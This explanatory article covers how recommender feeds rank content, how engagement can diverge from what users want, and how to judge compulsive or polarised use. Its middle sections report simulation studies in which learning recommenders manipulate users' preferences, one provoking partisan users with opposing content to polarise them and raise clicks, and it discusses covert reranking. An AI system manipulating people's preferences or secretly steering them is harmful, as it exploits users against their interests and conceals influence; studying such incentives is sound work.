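# How recommender systems should respond to users who seem addicted or increasingly polarised, and when reshaping their preferences is wrong

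## Recommenders, user models and two example users

A recommender picks and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for each user. Most people encounter one as the feed of a social media or video app, which supplies the next item without waiting for a search query. The recommender uses a user model, its stored estimate of a particular person, to predict how that person will respond to each item. Companies keep these estimates to fill feeds. The underlying records, such as when someone opens an app, how long each session lasts and which posts hold their attention, may also indicate that the person has trouble stopping or that their politics are growing more hostile.

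### How a feed is made

Commercial recommenders differ in detail, but many share a design outlined in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a paper by academics and staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. The system first retrieves candidates by running a fast, rough filter over a pool that may hold billions of items, minus those that break the platform's rules. The filter keeps a few hundred to a few thousand that might suit the user. The feed of X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company published much of its code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the published version gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed.

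Next, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate post, repost it, reply to it, watch its video or dismiss it. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, compares this reasoning to an actuary's, since the estimate for one person depends largely on how similar users responded to similar posts. A platform can therefore build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has given it little data. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi raise this as a privacy problem in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*.

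The third step turns these predictions into a ranking. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top. In X's 2023 code a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a joke, a 5% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. For an angry post about immigration the chances are 4%, 2% and 3%. The joke scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.335 and the angry post scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.445, so the angry post ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights held at their old values, the joke would score 0.25 and the angry post 0.19, so the order would flip although nothing about the user had changed. Li and Gao distinguish forecasting a reaction from setting its worth, which is a judgment the platform makes.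 X has since replaced its prediction model with one derived from its chatbot Grok, but it says the final score is still a weighted combination. Many systems then reorder the top items once more so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

In the last step, the system trains on the user's reaction. Watching to the end, replying or scrolling past updates the user model, which the system then uses to choose the next feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how this loop can preserve a mistake. A system that underestimates a user's interest in a subject rarely shows them posts about it, so it collects little evidence that would correct the estimate. The user's own tastes may also shift in response to what the feed shows.

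### Engagement

Engagement is what users observably do on a platform, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying and coming back. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that arises in ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On that definition, engagement is evidence of value, but it can mislead.

Companies maximise it partly because attention earns money. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in the third quarter, and that Reels, its short-video format, had reached an annual run rate of more than $50 billion. The link between attention and revenue is looser than these figures suggest. A subscription service needs people to stay subscribed, which is harder to optimise for than the next click, and even services funded by advertising often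 use separate recommenders for content and advertisements.

Behavioural signals are also convenient to collect. Every session produces thousands of them without extra effort from the user, whereas a survey interrupts people and covers only a handful of items. Platforms use other signals too, such as the credibility of a source and the "not interested" button. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. But few users press such buttons, so most of what a user model contains comes from behaviour.

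### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A recommender that ranks by engagement treats revealed preferences as a guide to what is good for the user. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the weakness of that assumption with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips and a host who refills it to please the guest. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which by watching the guest eat. They argue that even a platform designed only to make its users happy would make the same error if it learned from behaviour alone.

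For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected posts from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked each person whether they wanted to see posts like them. They compared posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking with the newest posts from accounts the person followed. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the engagement-based feed kept people on the site longer. Yet users rated its posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, a very small difference, and rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The gap between what the ranking chose and what users said they wanted was therefore modest and specific to politics. A later study of 715 X users, which Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises, compared people's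 feeds with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them, apparently because people react to what offends them.

Young adults who notice a gap between the news they want and the posts they engage with tend to blame the ranking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They chose participants who showed this gap, so the interviews show how users explain it but not how common it is.

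Stated preferences can also mislead, since people may answer carelessly or say what sounds respectable. Some researchers therefore aim at a third kind of preference. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes reflective preferences, which a person forms by considering goals and values over time and may not be able to state on demand.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for a person. It helps in comparing a feed that follows behaviour with one that serves the user, and a system can try to maximise it. The following example uses three videos and invented figures.

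| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers quarrelling in a car park | 9 | −2 |
| Football highlights | 6 | 1 |
| Guitar lesson | 3 | 5 |

If the feed has room for two videos, a system that maximises minutes shows the quarrel and the football, for 15 minutes and a total utility of −1. A system that maximises utility shows the lesson and the football, for 9 minutes and a utility of 6. Utility scores also let the system compare videos when it is unsure what the user will watch, which a ranking alone would not. If the user would skip the guitar lesson half the time, and get nothing from it when they did, its expected utility would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. That is still more than the utility of 1 from a football clip the user is certain to watch.

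A platform can measure how many minutes a user spends on it, but it has to infer the utility to the user. Whoever fills in the right-hand column decides what the system will treat as good for someone else.

### Nadia and Tom

Two invented users show why that matters. Most nights, Nadia opens a short-video app in bed and is still scrolling past 1 a.m., though she says she wants to stop. Over six months, Tom's political viewing has narrowed to increasingly hostile videos about the other side, and he says he is glad of what he has learned. A recommender that ranks by engagement would treat both users as satisfied.

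Nadia's situation fits Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model, in which a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and each item has a separate value for each self. When a video grips the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. Suppose that Nadia's reflective self wants ten videos on an average night, values each at 3, and values the sleep that each one displaces at 1. Any extra videos are worth nothing to her reflective self but still displace sleep. If a share *p* of videos grips her, she watches on average *p*/(1 − *p*) more than she wanted. With *p* at 50%, that is one extra video, and the night is worth 10 × (3 − 1) − 1 = 19. If the recommender gets better at picking videos that grip her and *p* rises to 95%, she watches 19 extra, and the night is worth 20 − 19 = 1. Her sessions have grown from 11 videos to 29,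 which would look like success on an engagement chart. At 96%, she watches 24 extra, and the night is worth 20 − 24 = −4. If Nadia foresees this, she deletes the app, and the platform loses one of its most active users without warning.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences should take priority. This is at least plausible for Nadia, because she has said as much herself. If her words express a settled wish and not a passing complaint about being tired, her use is compulsive, meaning use that a person wants to cut back but fails to.

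Tom's behaviour, by contrast, matches what he says he wants, so a platform that consulted his stated preferences might change little. Milli and colleagues tested a similar approach by taking the roughly twenty posts that each participant had rated, scoring them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and building a feed from the top ten. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based ones. But the improvement came mostly from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as frequent. Twenty posts is a small pool, and the engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them, so a larger pool might give a better result. Still, asking people like Tom what they want is not certain to reduce affective polarisation, the growing dislike of people on the other political side.

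One answer may not fit both users, because Nadia disowns her behaviour while Tom endorses his. Helping Nadia to stop arguably means acting on her own judgment against her impulses, whereas steering Tom elsewhere would mean setting someone else's judgment above his. Tom's endorsement may not settle the matter, though, because six months of the feed may have helped to produce it, and his hostility falls on people who never agreed to anything. In a starker case, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or must, thwart a user's expressed intention to watch dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders.

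### What a system could do

A platform that suspects a problem of either kind has roughly six courses open to it.

| Response | With Nadia | With Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Rank by predicted engagement at 1 a.m. as at noon | Keep supplying whatever he watches most |
| Inform | Show her how many nights this month she passed 1 a.m. | Show him how his range of sources has narrowed |
| Offer a tool | A bedtime limit that she can set | A slider for variety or hostility |
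| Add friction | Stop autoplay after midnight, or impose a pause | Ask him to confirm before he shares a hostile post |
| Rerank openly | Move gripping videos down late at night, and tell her | Move hostile posts down, and tell him |
| Rerank covertly | Make the same change and say nothing | Make the same change and say nothing |

Leaving the recommender unchanged is also a decision, because the platform chose the weights. Information and tools don't change the feed until the user acts, and users mostly do not. Barua and colleagues cite research in which people leave in-feed controls such as "show less" largely unused. Their own system, Compass, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that combines several of the responses. It notices patterns, suggests preferences such as "avoid video games", asks the user to confirm them, and then adds and removes videos to match. In a ten-day trial with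 15 people, Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times for a group that had to take the initiative. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without. The trial was very small and involved only people willing to install the extension, but it shows that open reranking can work on top of an existing commercial feed.

Users can also control the ranking directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents a system that lets people weight the values that matter to them and reorders their feed to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected those values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds.

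Platforms could rerank covertly with tools they already have. Luo and colleagues point out that platforms routinely raise the scores of particular videos to promote influencers, brands or political messages. The same method could lower the scores of hostile videos in Tom's feed without his knowledge. He would get the same feed as under open reranking, but he could not object to it or switch it off.

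We therefore need to ask whether a recommender should treat users like Nadia and Tom differently from other users at all, and when doing so would wrong them, even if it was well meant. Milano and colleagues argue that a recommender can do ethical damage by lowering someone's utility or by violating someone's rights, and that it can do the second without the first. They compare this to medicine, where a doctor who treats a patient negligently has wronged the patient even if the patient recovers. A covert change to Tom's feed might likewise wrong him even if it left him calmer and better informed.

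## How a recommender changes the preferences it learns

A platform can change what its users like even if it leaves its ranking alone. Tom's viewing history could look the same whether the app made him more hostile or he would have become so without it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that once people have used an adaptive system for a while, nobody can tell whether it serves their preferences well or has changed those preferences to match what it shows them.

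Psychologists know several ways a recommender could change people's preferences. People tend to like things more when they see them often. Their behaviour also shapes their preferences, so *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) treats each as a cause of the other. In a 2012 experiment that Ashton and Franklin cite, researchers secretly altered the preferences people had recorded, and participants often changed their views to match the false record. A recommender adds repetition by showing popular items to more people, which makes them more popular still, and training its next version on the resulting behaviour.

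Preference shifts like this are not necessarily bad. Nadia may take up the guitar because of a video and be glad she did. To judge a shift, we first need to know how much of it the recommender caused.

### Influence and the inaction baseline

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing what to show, and the inaction policy takes no action at any step. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over the paths a user's preferences could take under the inaction policy. A policy π influences the user when P(θ | π) differs from P(θ | inaction), where θ is one such path.

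Because the definition compares probabilities, it applies more easily to groups than to individuals. Suppose 10% of people like Tom would turn hostile without the app and 25% do with it. The app has influenced the group, but nobody can tell whether it changed Tom.

A recommender has an influence incentive when every policy that scores best on its objective moves the user's preferences off their baseline course. "Incentive" here describes the objective and does not imply a motive. A recommender can influence people as a side effect of ranking, without an incentive to do so, and it can have an incentive that it never learns to act on during training.

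These incentives matter most for recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. The reward is usually engagement, so it depends on how much the user values each item at that moment. If Tom enjoys a hostile video in June, the system receives the full reward even if he would have hated the video in January. The total can therefore rise because the system has learned Tom's tastes or because his tastes have become easier to satisfy.

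To measure a recommender's influence, we need to estimate what would have happened without it. Streaming platforms already hold back some recommendations, and *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses the resulting data to estimate what users would have played anyway. That gives a baseline for a single recommendation, but for Tom we would need one covering six months. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift in preferences away from a baseline and the shift at any single step, but it acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. For example, a teenager's tastes may change quickly even without an app.

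Even a perfect baseline for one user would miss the recommender's effect on what other people post. Clementson (2026) points out in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread. If Tom switched to a chronological feed, he would still see videos made to succeed in the ranked one.

### How far ahead the system plans

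A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in its objective. A myopic recommender has a horizon of one, so it optimises only for the user's next response. Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by identifying three ways the horizon affects a system's incentive to influence users.

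A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. If a shift takes at least 20 steps, a system with a horizon of 10 cannot carry it out during training. A recommender that scores only the next video cannot learn that showing a month of videos in a particular order would make a user a more reliable viewer, although it might show them in that order by chance.

A longer horizon also gives a system more time to recover the viewing it loses while changing a user's preferences. Suppose that Tom watches 50 minutes a day with his present tastes. Changing them takes ten days, during which he watches only 30 minutes a day, and afterwards he watches 60. The system loses 200 minutes during the change and then gains 10 a day, so it breaks even on day 30. It therefore has an incentive to change his tastes only if its horizon is longer than 30 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple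 case with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always creates the incentive, however much reward is lost at the start.

A longer horizon can also discourage harmful influence, if the harm later reduces engagement. Their example is clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust. With invented figures, suppose an honest headline gets 2 clicks every day, while a misleading one gets 3 today and only 1 a day afterwards because the user is disillusioned. Clickbait then gets more clicks over one day (3 against 2) but fewer over three days (5 against 6). Clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes an economic model by Samsun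 Knight with a similar result. In the model, a service that pursues immediate engagement while repetition changes its users' tastes can predict their choices very well and still satisfy them less over time.

No horizon is safe in general, because lengthening it helps only with harms that eventually reduce the reward. If Nadia deletes the app after months of bad nights, a system with a long enough horizon would count the loss. But Tom's contempt for his opponents may never reduce the time he spends on the platform.

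Some commercial recommenders already use longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has added to several parts of its service, including one for uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. In live tests these rewards raised engagement and retention. Rewarding new interests may help people discover things they already would have liked, or it may reward the system for creating those interests, and engagement data alone would not show which is happening.

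### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

The idea that recommenders might learn to change people was at first mostly an argument. Three groups then tested it on simulated users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a myopic system stays myopic. In their terms, an incentive is present if changing users would raise the system's score, but it may stay hidden from a system that gets no feedback on the later effects of its choices. They built a toy news site with several types of user, where a small neural network learned to predict the next click. Showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in that topic, and their loyalty to the site rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them.

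The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran 20 copies of the network and at regular intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra shift appeared only among networks that were right more than 60% of the time. The networks were still trained to predict clicks, but the outer layer selected for results over a longer period than each network's own training did. A company that tests rival rankings for several weeks and keeps the most engaging one arguably does something similar, even if each ranking is designed only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the networks among separate groups of users, so that no network could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but failed on the news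 site.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender system whose users had political views. The system made 30 recommendations in a row to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user received an item from the other side, their chance of clicking items from their own side tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

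Under that rule, a recommender can get more clicks by provoking the user first. Showing the strong-left user thirty left-wing items would get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing items were enough to reach the limit, the system would get 1 click from those and 15 from the next twenty left-wing items, for a total of 16. The learning algorithm found a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence it tested the user's leanings, in the second quarter it showed mostly material from the opposing side, and in the second half it showed material from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including partisan users it had not encountered in training. It did not use it on the centrist, because the rule gave it no way to polarise a centrist.

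Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a system exploits it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is stricter than the inaction baseline because it tests whether the system's choices depend on its power to change the user. They also found that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, yet repeated training still led to tampering. The comparison is imperfect, since ten random choices will include a few provocations, but it suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up tampering.

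*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to discourage recommenders from shifting users' preferences. The researchers trained a user model on 7,500 simulated histories to predict how preferences would change under a recommender before it was deployed. They then scored each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed (their inaction baseline), and added the three scores. Suppose a hostile video is worth 8 to Tom today, but would have been worth 1 to him in January and 2 after six months of random videos. Its total of 11 is lower than the 15 for a documentary worth 5 on every count, so the documentary wins. The last two scores penalise induced preference shifts, because creating a taste that the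 user would not otherwise have had adds little to the system's total score.

The table gives their results for recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
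| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by pushing users towards one region of the range of tastes, where what they chose would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to their original course. In practice a company would not know how users' preferences really change, so the researchers repeated the training with their learned user model in place of the simulated users. The penalised system still scored much higher on the sum, at 15.52 to 3.36.

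The penalised system gets about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system and about 8% less than the myopic one. The paper describes the loss as slight, but few companies would willingly accept a 30% drop. A random feed is also an unrealistic model of life without recommendations, because people normally search, follow accounts and ask friends. The penalty applies even to welcome changes, so Nadia's new interest in the guitar would count against the system that introduced her to it.

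### What simulated users can show

The researchers acknowledge that they built their simulated users to be influenceable. Krueger and colleagues note that preferences shift in their news site "by construction", Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule by hand, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulations are therefore not evidence of how easily real people change.

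These studies show that if recommendations can shift users in ways that raise later engagement, ordinary training methods can learn to exploit this without anyone pointing it out. The system in the tampering study had no representation of political opinion, only a record of what it had shown and which items the user had clicked. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extends the work to systems whose designers deliberately reward manipulation. Sparr also presents the work as a warning about future methods, not as proof that anyone uses them now.

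Different assumptions about users can change the outcome. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less of what a recommender offers as they notice it influencing their opinions. Under certain conditions the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on those opinions. Real users are at least partly reactive. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes a trial with 750 people in which participants who expected personal recommendations used likes and dislikes more than those who expected no recommendations. But users who know that a system is learning from them may still not notice how it is changing them.

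Newer simulations use language models instead of hand-written rules to simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of these agents browsed a film site that offered only action and horror, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. This resembles the effect of repeated exposure in people, but the agents may be reproducing a pattern in their training text. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations can follow feedback over long periods only by assuming how people behave. It adds that studies of real users are more lifelike but usually short and subject to the platforms' rules.

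### Barrier-to-exit

In 2019, Rakova and Chowdhury introduced a measure called barrier-to-exit, which estimates how much effort users must make to signal that their preferences have changed. It is one way to study real users over many years. For Nadia, the measure would reflect how many quarrel videos she has to skip before the app stops offering them.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each reader, category and period, he multiplied each book's rating by its relevance to the category and added up the results to get a score. He then set thresholds two standard deviations above and below the reader's recent average. A reader whose score went from above the upper threshold to below the lower one counted as having changed preferences, and the barrier was the sum of the scores in between. If a thriller fan scores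 3 in each of three periods on the way down, the barrier is 9.

After controlling for how active readers were, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. The trend is statistically very strong, but he does not consider it conclusive. Only about 50,000 of some 15 million people had rated enough books and changed their minds in the required way. The data include few observations from the early years and omit purchases and browsing, which Amazon's recommender relies on heavily. The measure also records how readers' ratings moved, not how the recommendations responded, so a change in who writes reviews or in the books on sale might produce the same trend. Without a comparable bookshop that has no recommender, we cannot attribute the increase to Amazon's algorithm.

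The underlying complaint still applies. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results, and whose feed keeps showing content about it after the friend gets good news. In October 2026 Meta gave Facebook users a way to describe their interests in their own words, which should make it easier to tell the recommender what they want. But Facebook combines those instructions with its existing signals, and the two can conflict. Nadia could ask for fewer quarrel videos at noon, for example, and then watch six of them at midnight. Trattner asks which should prevail when later behaviour contradicts the instructions.

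### Tests on real users

Rystrøm also suggests auditing these systems with fake accounts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), accounts run by a language model keep watching videos on a polarising topic while the researchers record how the feed changes. This can show what TikTok would offer someone who behaves like Tom, but not whether the feed would change that person's opinions, because a fake account has none. The results may also date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

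Experiments with people give more direct evidence. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each group more of one category, such as series or unscripted programmes. This design isolates the effect of recommendations on what people choose, but it does not show whether they kept any new taste once the extra recommendations stopped. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 participants, found that changing how a feed samples and ranks posts can change what people come to believe, though it used an experimental feed rather than a commercial one.

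Lasting changes in behaviour are hard to interpret, even in field experiments. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment in which a temporary campaign changed engagement even after it ended. The evidence suggested that this happened because the recommender had learned from users' reactions to the campaign. A researcher who looked only at viewing figures might have concluded that the users themselves had changed.

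The most direct evidence about a deployed feed comes from X, where Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. PsyPost (2026) reports that the seven-week experiment involved 4,965 people and that the algorithm moved political opinions to the right. This is influence in the sense defined above, with a chronological feed as the baseline. The shift could be a by-product of what the algorithm promotes, so the experiment does not show that X's system changed opinions because doing so raised engagement. To find out, researchers would need to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test to a commercial recommender, comparing it with one trained as if its users could not change. Only the company has the access to do this.

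## Telling compulsive use from heavy use

A platform may not be able to tell from its logs that Nadia's use is compulsive. A nurse who comes home at midnight and happily watches videos for two hours would leave much the same record. Whether the platform can distinguish the two users depends on what it counts as addiction and how much of that its logs capture.

### Three accounts of addiction

Clinicians diagnose an addiction from symptoms and their effect on a person's life. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychology researcher Esther Rincón lists tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect), withdrawal (feeling bad without it) and harmful consequences. On this view, watching videos in bed every night may be only a habit, but it starts to look like an addiction if someone becomes restless or irritable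 on a night when they can't.

Social media addiction is not in either of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes. The manuals do accept that some behaviour can be addictive. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) reports that both recognise gambling disorder, and that the ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which the DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study.

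Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers rely on questionnaires. *Maladaptive personality traits and their relations with online behavior* adapts the six-item Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale for Instagram. The scale covers preoccupation, use to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. *Body dissatisfaction, drive for thinness, and psychopathological symptoms in preadolescents* uses a longer Instagram scale that measures how often people try to cut down and fail. Logs record little of this. They could show that Nadia's sessions were getting longer, or that she returned after a week away, but not how she felt that week or whether lost sleep was hurting her work.

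Economists have a definition that needs no symptoms. For Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. Past consumption builds up a stock, which fades with time. A larger stock can make further consumption more attractive, but it can also make adding to the stock more costly, for example through worse health or lower earnings. Addiction requires the attraction to win:

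(σ + 2δ)α<sub>cs</sub> > −α<sub>ss</sub>

Here α<sub>cs</sub> is how much a larger stock raises the value of further consumption, −α<sub>ss</sub> is how fast the harm from adding to the stock rises, σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, and δ is how fast the stock fades. Suppose α<sub>cs</sub> is 1, −α<sub>ss</sub> is 0.6 and δ is 0.2. For a patient person with σ at 0.1, the left side is 0.5, so they are not addicted even though past use makes present use more attractive. For a less patient person with σ at 0.3, the left side is 0.7, so they are addicted.

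A company could look for this pattern in its logs, since the basic evidence is how much people used and when. But many other activities fit the pattern too. Becker and Murphy count work, music and religion among possible addictions, and they allow for beneficial ones. If an hour of guitar practice makes Nadia want to practise more tomorrow, her practice meets the definition just as her scrolling does. Their theory also assumes that people look ahead and follow consistent plans. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that, under these assumptions, governments would have reason to regulate an addictive good only for the harm it does to other people, so the theory gives no grounds for protecting Nadia from herself.

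Tests of the theory can also mislead. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* found that the standard test, applied to aggregate data, makes milk, eggs and oranges look addictive. This tends to happen with any product whose consumption in one period closely resembles consumption in the previous one. Economists have since proposed a version of the test that avoids the problem.

An account based on self-control fits Nadia's own complaint better. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) keeps Becker and Murphy's idea of habit and adds self-control problems, meaning that people consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. The evidence is then a gap between what a person planned and what they did. If Nadia means to put her phone down at 11.30 p.m. and stops at 1.10 a.m., the gap is 100 minutes. She resembles what philosophers call an unwilling addict.

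Logs show when Nadia stopped, but they show her plan only if she left a trace of it, for example by setting a time limit and then overriding it. Her own forecast of her use would be a poor substitute, because she may plan to stop at 11.30 while knowing that she won't. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott and colleagues found substantial self-control problems, yet the control group underestimated its future use by only 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. The self-control account also misses people who have given up making plans, and a gap between plan and use may be harmless if someone changes their mind for a good reason.

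### An addiction equation for short videos

In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure addiction from logs alone, using an equation based on that theory. They divided each user's history into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than an hour. They estimated the user's preference for each video, *p*, by adding the predicted probability of a click to the fraction of the video watched. If a user had a 60% predicted chance of clicking a video and watched it to the end, the video would score 1.6.

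They also converted the seconds spent on each video, *t*, into consumption, *C* = log₁₀(1 + *t*). On this scale 33 seconds counts as 1.53 and 99 seconds as 2. The addiction stock, *T*, is a discounted total of *C* for the earlier videos in the session. The equation they fitted was:

*p* = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*

The first term is the initial benefit of watching, and *b* sets how quickly that benefit levels off. The last term lets earlier watching change the value of watching now, and Xu and colleagues interpret *w* as the strength of the addiction.

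Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.1 (invented values), and Nadia watches a video for 99 seconds. At the start of a session *T* is 0, so *p* = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. When *T* is 2, the last term adds 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, so the same 99 seconds score 1.6. If *w* were −0.1, they would score 0.8, as if earlier videos had tired her.

Xu and colleagues fitted the equation to two public datasets. THU contains about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a mobile video platform. KuaiRec comes from the Chinese app Kuaishou and covers 1,411 users, almost all of whom saw all 3,327 videos in the set. The average *w* was positive in both. The ratio *a*/*b*, which gives the peak of the curve when the stock is zero, was 6.7 minutes for THU and 4.9 for KuaiRec. Xu and colleagues call this the duration of addiction and say that after the peak, users enter a recovery phase in which they tire and eventually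 stop.

They found almost no such pattern in data from the shopping site Taobao. In an app that mixes formats, it lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. *w* was near zero for users with fewer than 100 views, highest for those with 100 to 200, and moderate for those with more than 300, so it did not simply follow the amount people watched. The peak came later for the heaviest users.

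The researchers then trained a language model to simulate how long each user would watch each video, using the fitted equation as the reward. They reordered the simulated sessions with two algorithms that move less popular video categories up the list. The peak then came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* turned negative. They conclude that more varied feeds can reduce addiction and suggest that platforms adopt them for teenagers.

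### What a positive *w* could mean

A positive *w* might just reflect ordinary absorption. Someone enjoying a run of cookery videos may well like the fifth more than the first and be content to have watched them all. The equation cannot distinguish this from compulsion, because *p* is built from clicks and completion, and neither dataset, as Xu and colleagues use it, records whether anyone wanted to stop.

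Earlier videos may not even have caused the increase. When Nadia has a free evening, she is more likely to finish both early and late videos. The recommender may also learn during the session and choose better videos. Some people finish most of what they start, so in a regression that pools all users, they will have both a larger stock and higher preference scores. Any of these could make *w* positive without one video having any effect on the next, much as steady habits made milk look addictive.

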